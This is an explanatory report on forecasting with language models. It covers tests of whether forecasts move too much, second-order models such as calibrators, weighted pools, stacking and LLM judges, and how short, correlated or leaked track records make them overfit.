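The expected total is 0.25 in each case. For the court question, all of it comes from one jump of 50 points. For the campaign question, it comes from 0.0025 a day over an average of 100 days. For the gaffe question, the total depends heavily on whether the candidate makes a gaffe. Without one, the forecast rises from 50% to 100% in steps of less than a point, and the squares add up to only about 0.003. If there is a gaffe, the forecast drops to zero at once, and the total averages about 0.5.

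Suppose a planner has a project that gains $100 if the event happens and loses $100 if it doesn't. At a probability of 50%, going ahead today gains nothing on average. The table shows how much the planner gains by being able to wait until day 50.

| Question | Forecast on day 50 | Value of waiting until then |
|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | Still 50% | $0 |
| Campaign | On average 28 points away from 50%; in about a third of cases already 0 or 100% | $28 |
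| Gaffe | 71% if there has been no gaffe (a 71% chance), otherwise 0 | $29 |

Timing matters just as much to a trader who may have to sell early. Someone who bought a yes contract at 50 cents and needs the money on day 50 will get 50 cents back on the court question, but either 71 cents or nothing on the gaffe question. A lender who accepts the contract as security for a loan has the same concern, because the contract's price before it settles matters as much as its final value.

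A trader who is sure to hold the contract until the end and a planner who has to commit today can both ignore the timing, because they have an even chance of winning on each of the three questions.

A user has to ask about the timing directly, for example by asking when most of the relevant news will arrive, or how likely the forecast is to be above 70% or below 30% on day 50. The second question has a yes/no answer that can be scored later if it names a public forecast, such as a market price.

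Augenblick and Rabin show that when a forecast gives the average of a quantity, its expected total squared movement equals the variance of the quantity. Asset A's return has a variance of 0.96 (in squared percentage points) and asset B's has 3.84, so B's forecast return should have four times the total squared movement of A's. But for a yes/no contract on whether the asset will rise, the expected total is 0.24 in both cases, so even someone who watches the contract's price every minute cannot tell from it that B's return is more spread out.

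### Testing whether a forecast moves too much

Augenblick and Rabin turned the identity into a test that doesn't require judging what the right forecast was. The test measures the uncertainty remaining at any moment as p(1 − p). Over any period, a coherent forecaster's expected squared movement must equal the expected fall in uncertainty. Movement without a matching gain in certainty suggests that the forecaster keeps reacting to noise.

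For one step from p to q, the gap between movement and the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). It is positive when a forecast above 50% falls or a forecast below 50% rises. The test averages this gap over many steps and checks whether the average differs from zero by more than chance allows. The test therefore measures a tendency to drift back towards 50%, and it can't detect a problem with a step that starts exactly at 50%.

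Their rule of thumb is to use the test only when the squared movements in the data add up to at least 3, which would take about 12 resolved questions that start at 50%. One question is rarely enough unless its forecast moves an extreme amount. A coherent forecast that starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of its squared movements adding up to more than 2.69. A forecast that flipped between 40% and 60% every day would exceed 2.69 in about ten weeks.

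The ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty should be 1. For 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, it was 1.20, or 20% too much movement. Volunteers who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half. For prices on the betting exchange Betfair, the ratio was 1.05, or 1.01 without very small trades. For an algorithm that estimates baseball teams' chances during a game, it was 0.93, so the estimates moved slightly too little.

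The test can catch errors that a calibration check misses. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who forgets earlier evidence and forecasts from the latest signal alone. This person can be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts will move far too much. A language model that starts a new search every day, with no record of what it found the day before, could fail in much the same way.

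A ratio near 1 can also result from two errors that cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) sorts the steps by the time left until the question resolves, and concludes that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

### Do language models' forecasts pass?

Nobody appears to have published this test for a language model's daily forecasts of real events. Two studies come close, but their results suggest opposite conclusions.

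In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, partly on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. A judge model read each step of a model's reasoning and estimated the probability it expressed. The researchers checked whether the starting probability predicted the direction of later changes, which it shouldn't. When a model reasoned by itself on forecasting questions, the slope relating later changes to the starting probability was positive in all 18 combinations of model and prompt and averaged 0.037. On average, a forecast that started 30 points higher gained about one point more with each step. The researchers call this entrenchment, because the models tend to argue themselves further towards the view they started with. Set-ups with stronger entrenchment also had worse Brier scores. When two copies of a model debated each other,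 the slopes on forecasting questions were no longer distinguishable from zero.

This study measured movement within one piece of reasoning, with no news arriving, so it doesn't show how a forecast would change over weeks. The models it tested are also from 2024 and early 2025.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, ran the Augenblick–Rabin test itself on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose simulated laboratory experiments in rounds, seeing the results of each round before the next. A judge model estimated from their reasoning how likely they thought each ingredient was to be in the best recipe. These beliefs moved too much, most of all after the first batch of results. Akke and colleagues suggest that models become entrenched when they have strong prior views and no new data,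 and overreact when data arrive.

News about a forecasting question is closer to the second situation, but EvolveCast found that models changed their forecasts too little after reading a news item. The evidence doesn't show whether language models revise their forecasts of public events too much or too little.

Anyone who runs the test must first account for the spread between repeated runs. Random error in each reported probability adds twice its variance to the squared movement of every step, so even a rational forecaster would appear to move too much. Akke and colleagues confirmed this with a simulated rational agent, which failed the ordinary test but passed after they subtracted an estimate of the noise. The same error would lower the slopes that He and colleagues measured, so their positive slopes probably understate the entrenchment.

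For language models, this noise can be larger than the signal. GPT-5.1 has a run-to-run variance of about 0.011, so asking it for a new answer every day for 30 days adds about 0.65 to the total squared movement from noise alone. The total for a coherent 50% forecast should be only 0.25. A trader who bought and sold on each change in a single daily answer would therefore mostly be trading on noise. Averaging ten runs a day cuts the noise to about 0.065.

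## What a second-order model is and how it is trained

A second-order model takes the predictions of one or more other models as input, sometimes with facts about the question, and returns a corrected, combined or selected prediction. It is trained on a track record, meaning resolved questions and the forecasts that people or models made on them. Some errors in language models' forecasts follow patterns that a second-order model can learn from this record and correct. For example, a model's probabilities may be too close to 50%, lean towards yes, or err in the same direction on one kind of question.

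"Second-order" also has two other meanings in research. Wagner and Abend call a stated probability a second-order prediction because the model picks a probability distribution instead of an outcome. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) call a learner second-order if it outputs a distribution over probabilities, such as Dan's Beta(3, 2). Neither meaning involves one model judging another, but a single system, such as the calibrator built by Dai and colleagues, can combine all three ideas.

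Six kinds of second-order model are common. They run roughly from the most rigid to the most flexible.

### Calibrators

A calibrator turns one forecaster's probability into another probability and uses no other information about the question. The best-known form is Platt scaling, which works on log odds and has two parameters, a slope a and an intercept b:

corrected log odds = a × (original log odds) + b

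A slope above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and a slope below 1 moves them towards it. The Bridgewater system corrects its forecasts with a slope of 1.73 and no intercept, which turns 70% into 81%.

The intercept moves every forecast in the same direction, so it can correct a bias towards yes. If a model gives 55% when it should give 45%, an intercept of −0.40 corrects this, and it also lowers a 90% forecast to 86%.

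Correcting Cleo's forecasts takes both parameters, since she gave 5% to events that happen 10% of the time and 75% to events that happen 60% of the time. A slope of 0.64 and an intercept of −0.30 turn her figures into 10% and 60%, the same figures Ben gave. The fit is perfect only because Cleo uses two figures and the formula has two parameters. For an ordinary forecaster, a developer chooses the compromise with the best average score on past questions. The usual score is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual outcome.

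Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, adds a separate offset for each of the nine sources that supply ForecastBench's questions. Murphy does this because the model tends to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. A penalty on the square of each offset keeps it near zero unless the source's record clearly supports a larger one. But an offset moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction, so it can correct overconfidence only if most of them lie on the same side of 50%.

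Extremising averages several forecasts' log odds and multiplies the result by a constant above 1. Alur and colleagues prove that this is the same as applying Platt scaling to the average log odds, with the constant as the slope and no intercept. Forecasts of 60% and 90% average 75% as probabilities but 79% as log odds, and multiplying the log odds of these averages by 1.73 raises them to 87% and 90%. Alur and colleagues apply the slope to a single final forecast so that their supervising model can revise the forecast first.

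Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function that best matches the outcomes, without assuming a formula for the curve. Suppose a forecaster gave 20% to ten events, 30% to another ten and 60% to ten more, and three, two and seven of them happened, respectively. The 20% events happened more often than the 30% events, so the method merges those two groups. Five of the 20 merged events happened, so forecasts of 20% and 30% both become 25%. Forecasts of 60% become 70%. Isotonic regression can correct errors of almost any shape, but the number of steps it has to estimate grows with the data.

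A calibrator of this kind cannot reverse the ranking of two forecasts. If a model gives one question 70% and another 60%, Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the first above the second, and isotonic regression can at most make them equal. Platt scaling therefore leaves AUROC unchanged, and isotonic regression changes it only by creating ties. Murphy's offsets can reorder two questions only if they come from different sources.

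### Weighted pools

Reordering questions takes extra information, and the obvious place to get it is a second forecaster. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the example of a market that puts 70% on a cut in American interest rates while a language model gives 55%. A weighted pool moves part of the way from one to the other. If g is the market's forecast and f is the model's, the pool is

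h = g + λ(f − g),

where λ is the weight on the model. With λ = 0.2, the pooled forecast is 67%.

The best weight follows from the Brier score. Let y be the outcome (1 or 0), e = g − y the market's error and d = f − g the model's disagreement with the market. The pool's error is then e + λd, and its expected Brier score is

E[(e + λd)²] = E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²].

This is a parabola in λ. Its lowest point is at λ = −E[de] / E[d²], where the pool's score is better than the market's by E[de]² / E[d²]. E[de] is negative when the model tends to be lower than the market where the market is too high, and higher where the market is too low. The best weight on the model is then positive, even if the model's own forecasts are poor.

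Suppose a market puts 60% on each of 100 questions, and 60 of the events happen. A badly overconfident model gives 90% to half of the questions and 10% to the other half.

| | First 50 questions | Other 50 questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that happened | 35 (70%) | 25 (50%) | |
| Market | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| Model | 90% | 10% | 0.330 |
| Pool | 67% | 48% | 0.231 |

The model scores worse than always answering 50%, but it disagrees with the market in the right direction on both groups. It is 30 points above the market on the first group, where the market is on average 10 points too low, and 50 points below it on the second, where the market is on average 10 points too high. So E[de] = (−0.1 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5) / 2 = −0.04, E[d²] = (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17, and the best weight is 0.04 / 0.17 ≈ 0.24. The pool scores close to 0.230, the best possible for anyone who can only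 tell the two groups apart. If 30 events had happened in each group, the model's disagreements would have been unrelated to the market's errors, and the best weight would have been zero.

The parabola is symmetric around its lowest point, with the market alone at λ = 0 and the model alone at λ = 1, so the model is more accurate than the market only if its best weight is above one half. The less accurate forecaster gets less than half the weight, but its share can still be large. Alur and colleagues fitted such a pool on 1,610 prediction-market questions. Their system was less accurate than the market price but still got about a third of the weight.

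A model that copies the market adds no information to the market's forecast, so Tiwari and colleagues hid that forecast from their language models. When they revealed it, the models' own scores improved, but the best possible gain from pooling fell by about half.

The idea is much older than language models. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the search for optimal weights to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, who minimised the variance of the combined forecast's error. Their method requires estimating the variance of each forecaster's errors and the covariance of every pair, or 55 numbers for ten forecasters. A plain average needs none of these estimates and is famously hard to beat.

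Some developers restrict the weights to between 0 and 1. Tiwari and colleagues require only that they sum to 1, and about a fifth of their fitted weights are negative. A negative weight can make sense when two models share an error, because subtracting some of one model's forecast cancels part of the error in the other's. Negative weights can also push the pooled forecast below 0% or above 100%. This happened for 2% of forecasts, and the system resets those to the nearest limit.

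A pooled forecast with no negative weights always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts it combines. Like a plain average, it therefore stays too close to 50% when the forecasters have separate evidence, so developers often apply a calibrator after pooling.

### Stacking

Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, treated the combination of models as a learning problem of its own. The first-level models make predictions, and a second-level model learns how outcomes depend on them. A common version has five steps:

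1. Split the training cases into ten parts.
2. Train every first-level model on nine parts and record its predictions for the tenth. Repeat until each part has been the tenth once.
3. Build a new table with one row per case, containing each model's prediction and the true outcome.
4. Train the second-level model on this table.
5. Retrain the first-level models on all the cases. For a new case, feed their predictions into the second-level model.

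The second step ensures that no prediction in the new table comes from a model that trained on that case. If a first-level model memorised its training cases, its predictions for them would be perfect. A second-level model trained on those predictions would give that first-level model all the weight, and the combination would be useless on new cases. *Ranking Creative Language Characteristics in Small Data Scenarios* (2020) explains that predicting parts of the data the models were not trained on stops the second level from favouring a model that overfits.

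This procedure doesn't work as is for language models, because they come already trained on most of the internet. Instead, each question must resolve after the model's training data end, and the model's searches must not return pages published after the forecast date. Tiwari and colleagues used only forecasts dated at least 31 days after each model's training cutoff, though they concede that this can't prove there was no leakage. They also used time order instead of random parts, so that each combined forecast uses only outcomes known on its date. Random parts would let questions from December help to forecast the previous June.

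Wolpert showed that familiar methods are special cases of stacking. Averaging uses a second-level model that ignores the training data, and choosing the model with the best past score uses one that puts all its weight on a single input. He called both second-level models "extraordinarily dumb" and expected cleverer ones to do better. He admitted that choosing the models and inputs was a "black art".

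In *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (first published in 1999), Ting and Witten (2011) stacked three classifiers on ten data sets with between 200 and 20,000 cases. Stacking worked reliably only when the second level received probabilities instead of class labels. Of the four second-level methods they tried, only the simplest, a weighted sum of the probabilities, was suitable.

Forecasters now also try more flexible versions. Tiwari and colleagues built a logistic stacker with 14 inputs, which include the log odds of the market and of four language models, each model's gap from the market, the spread among the models and the time until the question resolves. It also has a separate intercept for each of nine question sources. A second version lets all the weights vary by source, which gives it about 150 parameters, and a third uses up to 500 small decision trees. Unlike calibrators and fixed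 pools, these stackers can learn, for example, to give language models more weight on distant questions or when the language models agree with one another.

### Meta-labelling

Wolpert also proposed stacking for a single first-level model. The second model predicts the first one's error on each case, and the system subtracts half of that estimate from the first model's prediction, as a precaution. Traders use a related method called meta-labelling, which the finance researcher Marcos López de Prado introduced. *Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance* (2025) describes it as a primary model that predicts whether a price will go up or down and a secondary model that estimates how reliable that prediction is.

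Suppose a language model signals a trade whenever its probability is at least 10 points above the market price. The secondary model is trained on past signals, each labelled 1 if the trade made money and 0 if it didn't. The inputs might be the size of the gap, the days remaining, the trading volume and how much the language model's probability varies between runs. For a new signal, the secondary model estimates the probability that the trade will make money, and the trader acts only if that probability is above a chosen cutoff.

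Suppose 55 of 100 signals are profitable, and each trade wins or loses $1. Taking them all earns $10. If the secondary model approves 40 signals, of which 28 are profitable, the trader earns $16 and is right 70% of the time instead of 55%, but misses 27 profitable trades. The share of signals approved, 40% here, is the execution rate.

A meta-labelling model can veto a signal, and some traders also use its output to set the size of the bet. In this form it can't reverse a signal or find trades that the primary model missed. If it is trained only on whether trades made a profit, it would approve Asset B, which makes a profit more often than not but loses money on average.

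### Gates

A gate varies the weights in a pool of forecasts by type of question. Tiwari and colleagues propose a system that combines an outside forecast, such as a market price, with forecasts from four language models. It has one set of weights for all questions and another for each of nine question sources. A question's source is known as soon as it arrives.

Some sources have few resolved questions, so the gate shrinks each source's weights towards the common ones. It averages the two, giving the source's own weights a share of n / (n + 50), where n is the source's number of resolved questions. Suppose the best common weight on a language model is 0.15, but the best weight for one source's record is 0.65. With 10 resolved questions, the gate uses 0.15 + (10/60) × 0.50 = 0.23. With 50 it uses 0.40, and with 450 it uses 0.60.

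The constant 50 is one of several safeguards set in advance. The gate returns the outside forecast unchanged until 150 questions have resolved. A penalty on large weights pulls the weights towards equality. An isotonic calibrator corrects the pooled forecast, but only once it has 150 earlier pooled forecasts to learn from.

Tiwari and colleagues also derive how much the Brier score can improve if each source has its own weight. The gain for a source is E[d²], the mean squared difference between the model's and the market's probabilities, times the squared difference between that source's best weight and the best common weight. The overall gain is the average over all questions. If two equally common sources have best weights of 0.1 and 0.3, and the model typically differs from the market by 20 points, the gain is 0.04 × 0.1² = 0.0004. Errors in estimating the weights reduce this gain.

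### LLM judges

The models described so far use only numbers. An LLM judge is a language model that also reads the reasoning behind the forecasts. If four runs put the Anthropic question near 60% and a fifth gives 71%, citing a new court filing, a judge can look up the filing, whereas an average gives the fifth run a weight of one fifth whether or not the filing exists.

Alur and colleagues compared three designs that each receive ten forecasts. The simplest must pick one. Another reads them all and writes its own. The third, which they adopted, is the supervising model that searches for evidence on the agents' disagreements before it revises the forecast. They added the search step after finding that a model without it gave too much weight to outlying opinions.

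A judge of this kind can overfit even though it has no fitted weights, because its developers write the prompt, choose the examples and set the rule for accepting revisions, usually after seeing which versions scored well on past questions. A developer who tests six prompts on last year's questions and keeps the best one has fitted a parameter with six possible values. Alur and colleagues avoided tuning their slope on the benchmark, but they compared the three judges on the same 498 questions they used to score the finished system. When Murphy tried a similar judge on later ForecastBench questions, it did worse than a plain average.

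Training can also change the judge's weights, as Yuan and colleagues did with their reviser. The judge then has billions of adjustable parameters as well as a prompt.

| Kind | Parameters | Data needed | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrator | A slope and an intercept, or the steps of an isotonic curve | One forecaster's past probabilities and the outcomes | How far that forecaster's figures are from observed frequencies |
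| Weighted pool | One weight per forecaster, summing to 1 | Several forecasters' probabilities for the same questions, and the outcomes | Whose disagreements correct the others' errors |
| Stacking | From a few weights to hundreds of decision trees | Out-of-sample predictions from every model, any facts about the questions, and the outcomes | How outcomes depend on all the inputs together |
| Meta-labelling | Those of whichever classifier the trader chooses | Past signals, the conditions at the time, and whether each trade paid | Which signals to act on |
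| Gate | One common set of weights and one for each type of question | The same as for a pool, with the type of each question | How much to trust each forecaster on each type |
| LLM judge | No fitted weights unless trained, but a chosen prompt, examples and acceptance rule | Forecasts with their reasoning, and resolved questions for comparing versions | Which instructions scored best in the past |

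## Why second-order models overfit on short track records

All of these models learn from resolved questions, each of which provides only a yes or no, however long the reasoning behind the forecast. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the events that a language model puts at 60% happen 60% or 65% of the time. Among n such events, the observed share typically misses the true rate by 0.49/√n, which is 9 percentage points for 30 events. It takes about 400 events for twice the typical miss to fall below 5 points.

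A flexible enough second-order model will fit these misses as if they were real features of the forecaster. It overfits, so its corrections improve the forecasts in the track record but make forecasts on new questions worse.

### The price of a fitted weight

The simplest case is the pool of a market and a language model, which has one weight, λ. As before, e is the market's error on a question and d is how far the model's forecast lies above the market's, so the pool's error is e + λd. Let λ* be the weight that would be best over an endless supply of similar questions, and u = e + λ*d the error that remains at that weight. Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the weight with the lowest average squared error on the n questions in the record. That weight is

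λ̂ = λ* − Σdu / Σd²,

where Σ means the sum over the record. The average of d × u over endless questions is zero, because otherwise a different weight would do better. In a short record, Σdu still comes out somewhat above or below zero by chance, and the fitted weight absorbs that chance.

If the size of u doesn't depend on d, the variance of λ̂ is about σ² / (n × E[d²]), where σ² is the average of u², in other words the Brier score of the ideal pool. On a new question, a weight that is off by some amount adds the square of that amount times E[d²] to the expected Brier score. Multiplying the two gives

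expected cost of fitting = σ² / n.

In the earlier example of a market and a badly overconfident model, the best weight was 0.24 and improved the Brier score by 0.0094. With 100 questions, the fitted weight would typically be off by 0.12, which would reduce the improvement by an expected 0.23 / 100 = 0.0023, leaving most of it. With 25 questions, the expected reduction would be 0.23 / 25 = 0.0092, almost the entire improvement.

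The amount of disagreement between two forecasters, E[d²], cancels out of the expected loss from overfitting their weights, but the gain from weighting them is proportional to it. Weighting two forecasters who almost always agree therefore carries the same expected loss as weighting two who often differ, and achieves far less. This matters for language models because *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts on questions from Metaculus's AI tournaments.

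Fitting k weights adds about k × σ² / n to the error. Suppose a developer combines five forecasters and gives them separate weights for each of nine question types. The five weights for each type must sum to 1, which leaves four free weights per type and 36 in all. If the ideal combination has a Brier score of 0.075, fitting adds 36 × 0.075 / 200 = 0.0135 to the score with 200 resolved questions, and about 0.0005 with 5,000.

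Better weights typically improve the score by perhaps 0.0025. For comparison, each step of the Bridgewater system, from adding search to the final correction, improved the score by 0.0015 to 0.0049. So a developer with 5,000 questions keeps most of the gain, but with 200 questions the loss from overfitting is more than five times the gain.

The developer won't see the overfitting in the track record, because fitting improves the score on the training questions by about as much as it worsens the score on new ones. With 200 training questions, the fitted combination of the five forecasters would score about 0.0615 on those questions, which is better than the ideal weights would score. On new questions it would score about 0.0885, worse than the 0.0775 from a plain average of the forecasters.

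The break-even point is about 1,080 questions. FutureEval's spring season had 297 left after annulments, so reaching it would take nearly four seasons of that size. The rule also slightly underestimates overfitting on short records. With only 22 questions per type, the added error would be nearer 0.017 if the disagreements followed a bell curve.

Simpler models overfit less. A calibrator with a slope and an intercept loses about 0.0008 to overfitting when trained on 200 questions. Without a penalty on large weights, the stacker with about 150 parameters that Tiwari and colleagues built would lose 0.056 on the same questions, and at 5,000 questions overfitting would still cancel most of a 0.0025 gain.

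### Questions that resolve together

The rule assumes that every question is a separate piece of evidence, but forecasting questions often are not, because one election or war can decide dozens of them.

A standard formula from survey research converts such a record into the number of independent questions it is worth. If the n questions come in groups of m, and any two questions in a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

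n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With a correlation of 0.3, 200 questions in groups of ten are equivalent to 200 / 3.7, or about 54, independent questions. Using 54 instead of 200 in the rule for added error raises the error from fitting the 36 weights from 0.0135 to 0.05. Strictly, the formula applies to an average, such as a Brier score. The error from fitting weights increases this much only if the forecasters also disagree in the same direction across the questions in each group, as they will when one forecaster has a firm view of who will win the election.

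*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a calibrated forecaster never scores best. A hidden fair coin decides whether a whole series of other coins will land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. One forecaster always says 67%, another always says 33%, and the calibrated forecaster says 50%. If the other coins favour heads, the forecasters' average logarithmic scores per flip are −0.64, −0.87 and −0.69, where closer to zero is better. If they favour tails, the first two scores swap and the calibrated forecaster again comes second.

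A stacker trained on 200 of these flips would put its weight on whichever forecaster had guessed the hidden coin, and it would be no better than chance on the next series. The correlation between two flips is only 0.11, but by the formula the 200 flips are equivalent to fewer than nine independent ones, and a million would be equivalent to only about nine. Paleka and colleagues compare the hidden coin to the 2024 American presidential election, which affected many questions about 2025, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments.

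Repeated versions of one question cause the same trouble less obviously. Murphy fits a calibrator to ForecastBench forecasts and tests it by leaving out one record at a time, so each forecast's correction is learned from all the others. But the 400 cases come from 355 distinct questions and produce 791 outcomes, because questions drawn from data series resolve at several dates. When the test leaves out a forecast of whether a share price will be higher after 30 days, the outcomes for the same share after 7 and 90 days can stay in the training data. If the price jumped in the first week, all three probably resolved yes.

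Murphy concedes that the resulting estimates may be optimistic and don't establish how well the calibrator would do on unseen questions. The remedy is to leave out all the records of a question together, as Murphy did when tuning how to combine repeated runs. When several questions depend on the same election, a careful tester would leave them all out together.

### Choosing the best of fifty prompts

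When a developer keeps the best-scoring of several prompts for an LLM judge, luck inflates the winner's score. Suppose the developer scores 50 equally good prompts on the same 100 resolved questions, so that only luck separates their scores. The highest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will appear to beat the average prompt by about 2.25 standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score.

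Suppose a prompt's Brier score on a single question typically differs from the average prompt's by 0.08. (Moving a forecast from 60% to 70% improves the score by 0.07 if the event happens.) The standard error of the average difference over 100 questions is then 0.08 / √100 = 0.008.

| Equally good prompts tried | Winner's average lead, in standard errors | False gain in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
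| 2 | 0.56 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.026 |

Even two prompts produce a false gain twice the real gain of 0.0025 that the developer might hope for. The false gain grows slowly with the number of prompts, so trying fewer prompts helps less than testing them on more questions.

If the prompts are equally good, picking the winner does no harm except to give the developer a wrong idea of how good the system is. If they differ, the winner will on average be slightly better than the rest, but by much less than it seems. If the true differences are typically 0.0025, the winner's apparent lead would be about 0.019, of which 0.0017 would be real.

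Traders routinely test thousands of strategies on the same historical prices, and in finance the resulting problem is called backtest overfitting, where a backtest is a trial on past data. In a 2015 paper that Paleka and colleagues cite, Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu defined the probability of backtest overfitting as the chance that the version with the best score on one part of the record does worse than the median version on the rest. For 50 equally good prompts, it is 50%. For the prompts with small true differences, choosing on 50 of the questions and checking on the other 50 gives about 46%. A developer who ran that check would learn that choosing the top scorer was little better than choosing at random.

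General rules about what makes a good combination don't rule out many candidates either. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) tests whether committees of language models score higher when their members disagree more, using 498 candidate committees. Among committees of equal size, the correlation between disagreement and score was 0.21 on one benchmark, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. There was no such effect on another benchmark. The paper concludes that the link is too weak for choosing a committee.

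Candidates should at least face the same questions. Murphy compared 12 versions of a forecasting system on 400 questions and found that differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, while differences between versions accounted for only 2.7%. Getting easier questions would raise a prompt's score more than any improvement to the prompt could.

### When the answers leak into the record

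Stacking depends on held-out cases, but a developer can't hold out last year's news from a language model that has already read it.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, show that a test of a model's predictions is valid only if no overlap between its training data and the test affects its performance. They gave GPT-4o the first half of each description of 10,000 bills introduced in the American Congress between 1973 and 2016 and asked it to complete them. It completed 344 word for word. When they told it to ignore anything after the date of the bill, it still completed 330 word for word.

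They also treat GPT-4o's 91% to 92% accuracy in predicting whether each bill passed as a sign of leakage. This is weaker evidence than the verbatim completions, which are much harder to explain without leakage. Only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so predicting failure every time would have been more accurate than GPT-4o.

Even a partial memory of the outcome can improve a model's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes a leaked forecast as lying a share w of the way from the honest forecast to the outcome. The leak multiplies the error by 1 − w and the Brier score by (1 − w)². If the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, the score is 0.36. When w is 0.5, the forecast rises to 70% and the score falls to 0.09, which is 75% of the greatest possible improvement. When w is 0.3, the improvement is 51% of the maximum.

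Zhang and Stadie tested this by planting leaks. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on text that differed only in whether its news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions gave the outcomes. A single document that gave the answer improved the Brier score of the copy that saw the outcomes by about 0.01 relative to the other copy's. Sixteen documents improved it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. When no document gave the answer, there was no improvement. With 64 documents, the improvement ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

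So the gain from one news story can be four times what a developer hopes to get from better weights. A pool fitted to such a record would give the leaky model too much weight, and that model's advantage would disappear in live use. Leakage would also mislead a calibrator. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would give 60% to each event in a group, and 60% of them happen. With the answers partly leaked, it gives 80% to those that happened and 30% to the others. Because every event at 80% happened and none at 30% did, the calibrator learns to push forecasts towards 0 and 100%. In live use, it would do the same to forecasts of 60% that were already well calibrated.

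Developers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, because training data are more useful for predicting the months just after they end than later ones. Zhang and Stadie also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone, however many there are, cannot distinguish this legitimate advantage from leakage.

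Comparing a model with one known to be clean can help identify leakage. Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 in GPT-5.5's advantage at its cutoff, which suggests leakage. They found no significant leakage in five other models that had looked suspicious, but the smallest effects those tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.098. The results therefore offer some reassurance about a claim that a model is far better than the market, but they can't rule out leakage as the source of a 0.0025 improvement from new weights.

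Some leaks come from the way developers build the record. Paleka and colleagues describe a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a test run in 2025 includes only resolved questions, the answer has to be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and 10% in another could be answered this way.

Questions that developers write from news reports have a similar flaw, since newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't. A small language model from 2021, trained on earlier questions and given no news, correctly answered more than 80% of the yes/no questions in one such set, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy on Metaculus questions was 55%. A stacker or judge that reads the question text could learn the same shortcuts, which would be useless on questions written before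 the event.

Search engines also leak later information, even with a date limit. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date had no particular link to politics until 2021. Murphy's system used four defences, including a language model that screens the results, but an audit still found later information in 1.5% of the results it kept. If each forecast drew on 30 results and the leaks fell at random, more than a third of forecasts would have used at least one leaked result.

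### The record ages

The safest track record consists of forecasts made before the questions resolved. It grows only as fast as questions resolve, and it is out of date as soon as the model changes. Paleka and colleagues point out that the time between a model's training cutoff and its replacement has been getting shorter, which leaves fewer questions for testing each model.

The questions in a short track record also tend to be ones that resolve quickly. ForecastBench publishes 500 questions every two weeks. Murphy reports that by April 2026, about 300 of the 500 from a given date the previous autumn had resolved, including about 100 of the 250 from prediction markets. A second-order model trained on that record has learned mainly from events settled within five months, so it may predict poorly on a question about 2030.

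Alur and colleagues note that old question sets become unusable for new models, whose training data include the answers. Old models' past forecasts remain uncontaminated by the answers, but they describe models that nobody uses any more. A model can also change while keeping its name. Ludwig and colleagues cite Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024), who found that the same prompt to GPT-4o gave different results from month to month, though OpenAI had announced no change.

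The same formula gives the error added by an outdated weight. Suppose a language model typically differs from the market by 20 points, so that E[d²] is 0.04, and the best weight for a new version is 0.25 higher than for the old one. Using the old weight adds 0.04 × 0.25² = 0.0025 to the Brier score. This increase is as large as the typical gain, and adding more old questions to the record won't reduce it.

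A developer therefore has to choose between a short recent record, which makes the weights noisy, and a long one, which makes them stale.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists ran into this problem decades before language models. In 1989, Robert Clemen reviewed the research on combining forecasts and asked why the plain average did so well. In 2004, James Stock and Mark Watson forecast output growth in seven developed countries and found the plain average among the best methods. They coined the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that simple combinations match or beat those with carefully fitted weights. Most of this research is on quantities such as growth and inflation, with forecasts scored by mean squared error, which is the Brier score for yes/no outcomes.

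Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) collect the explanations in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. The best known is the error that comes from estimating the weights. Smith and Wallis analysed this in 2009 for two forecasters who deserve equal weight, where a fitted weight can only add noise. Graham Elliott showed in 2011 that even the ideal weights often improve on equal weights by too little to make up for that error. Other researchers blame changes in the economy that make old weights wrong, which is the ageing problem again.

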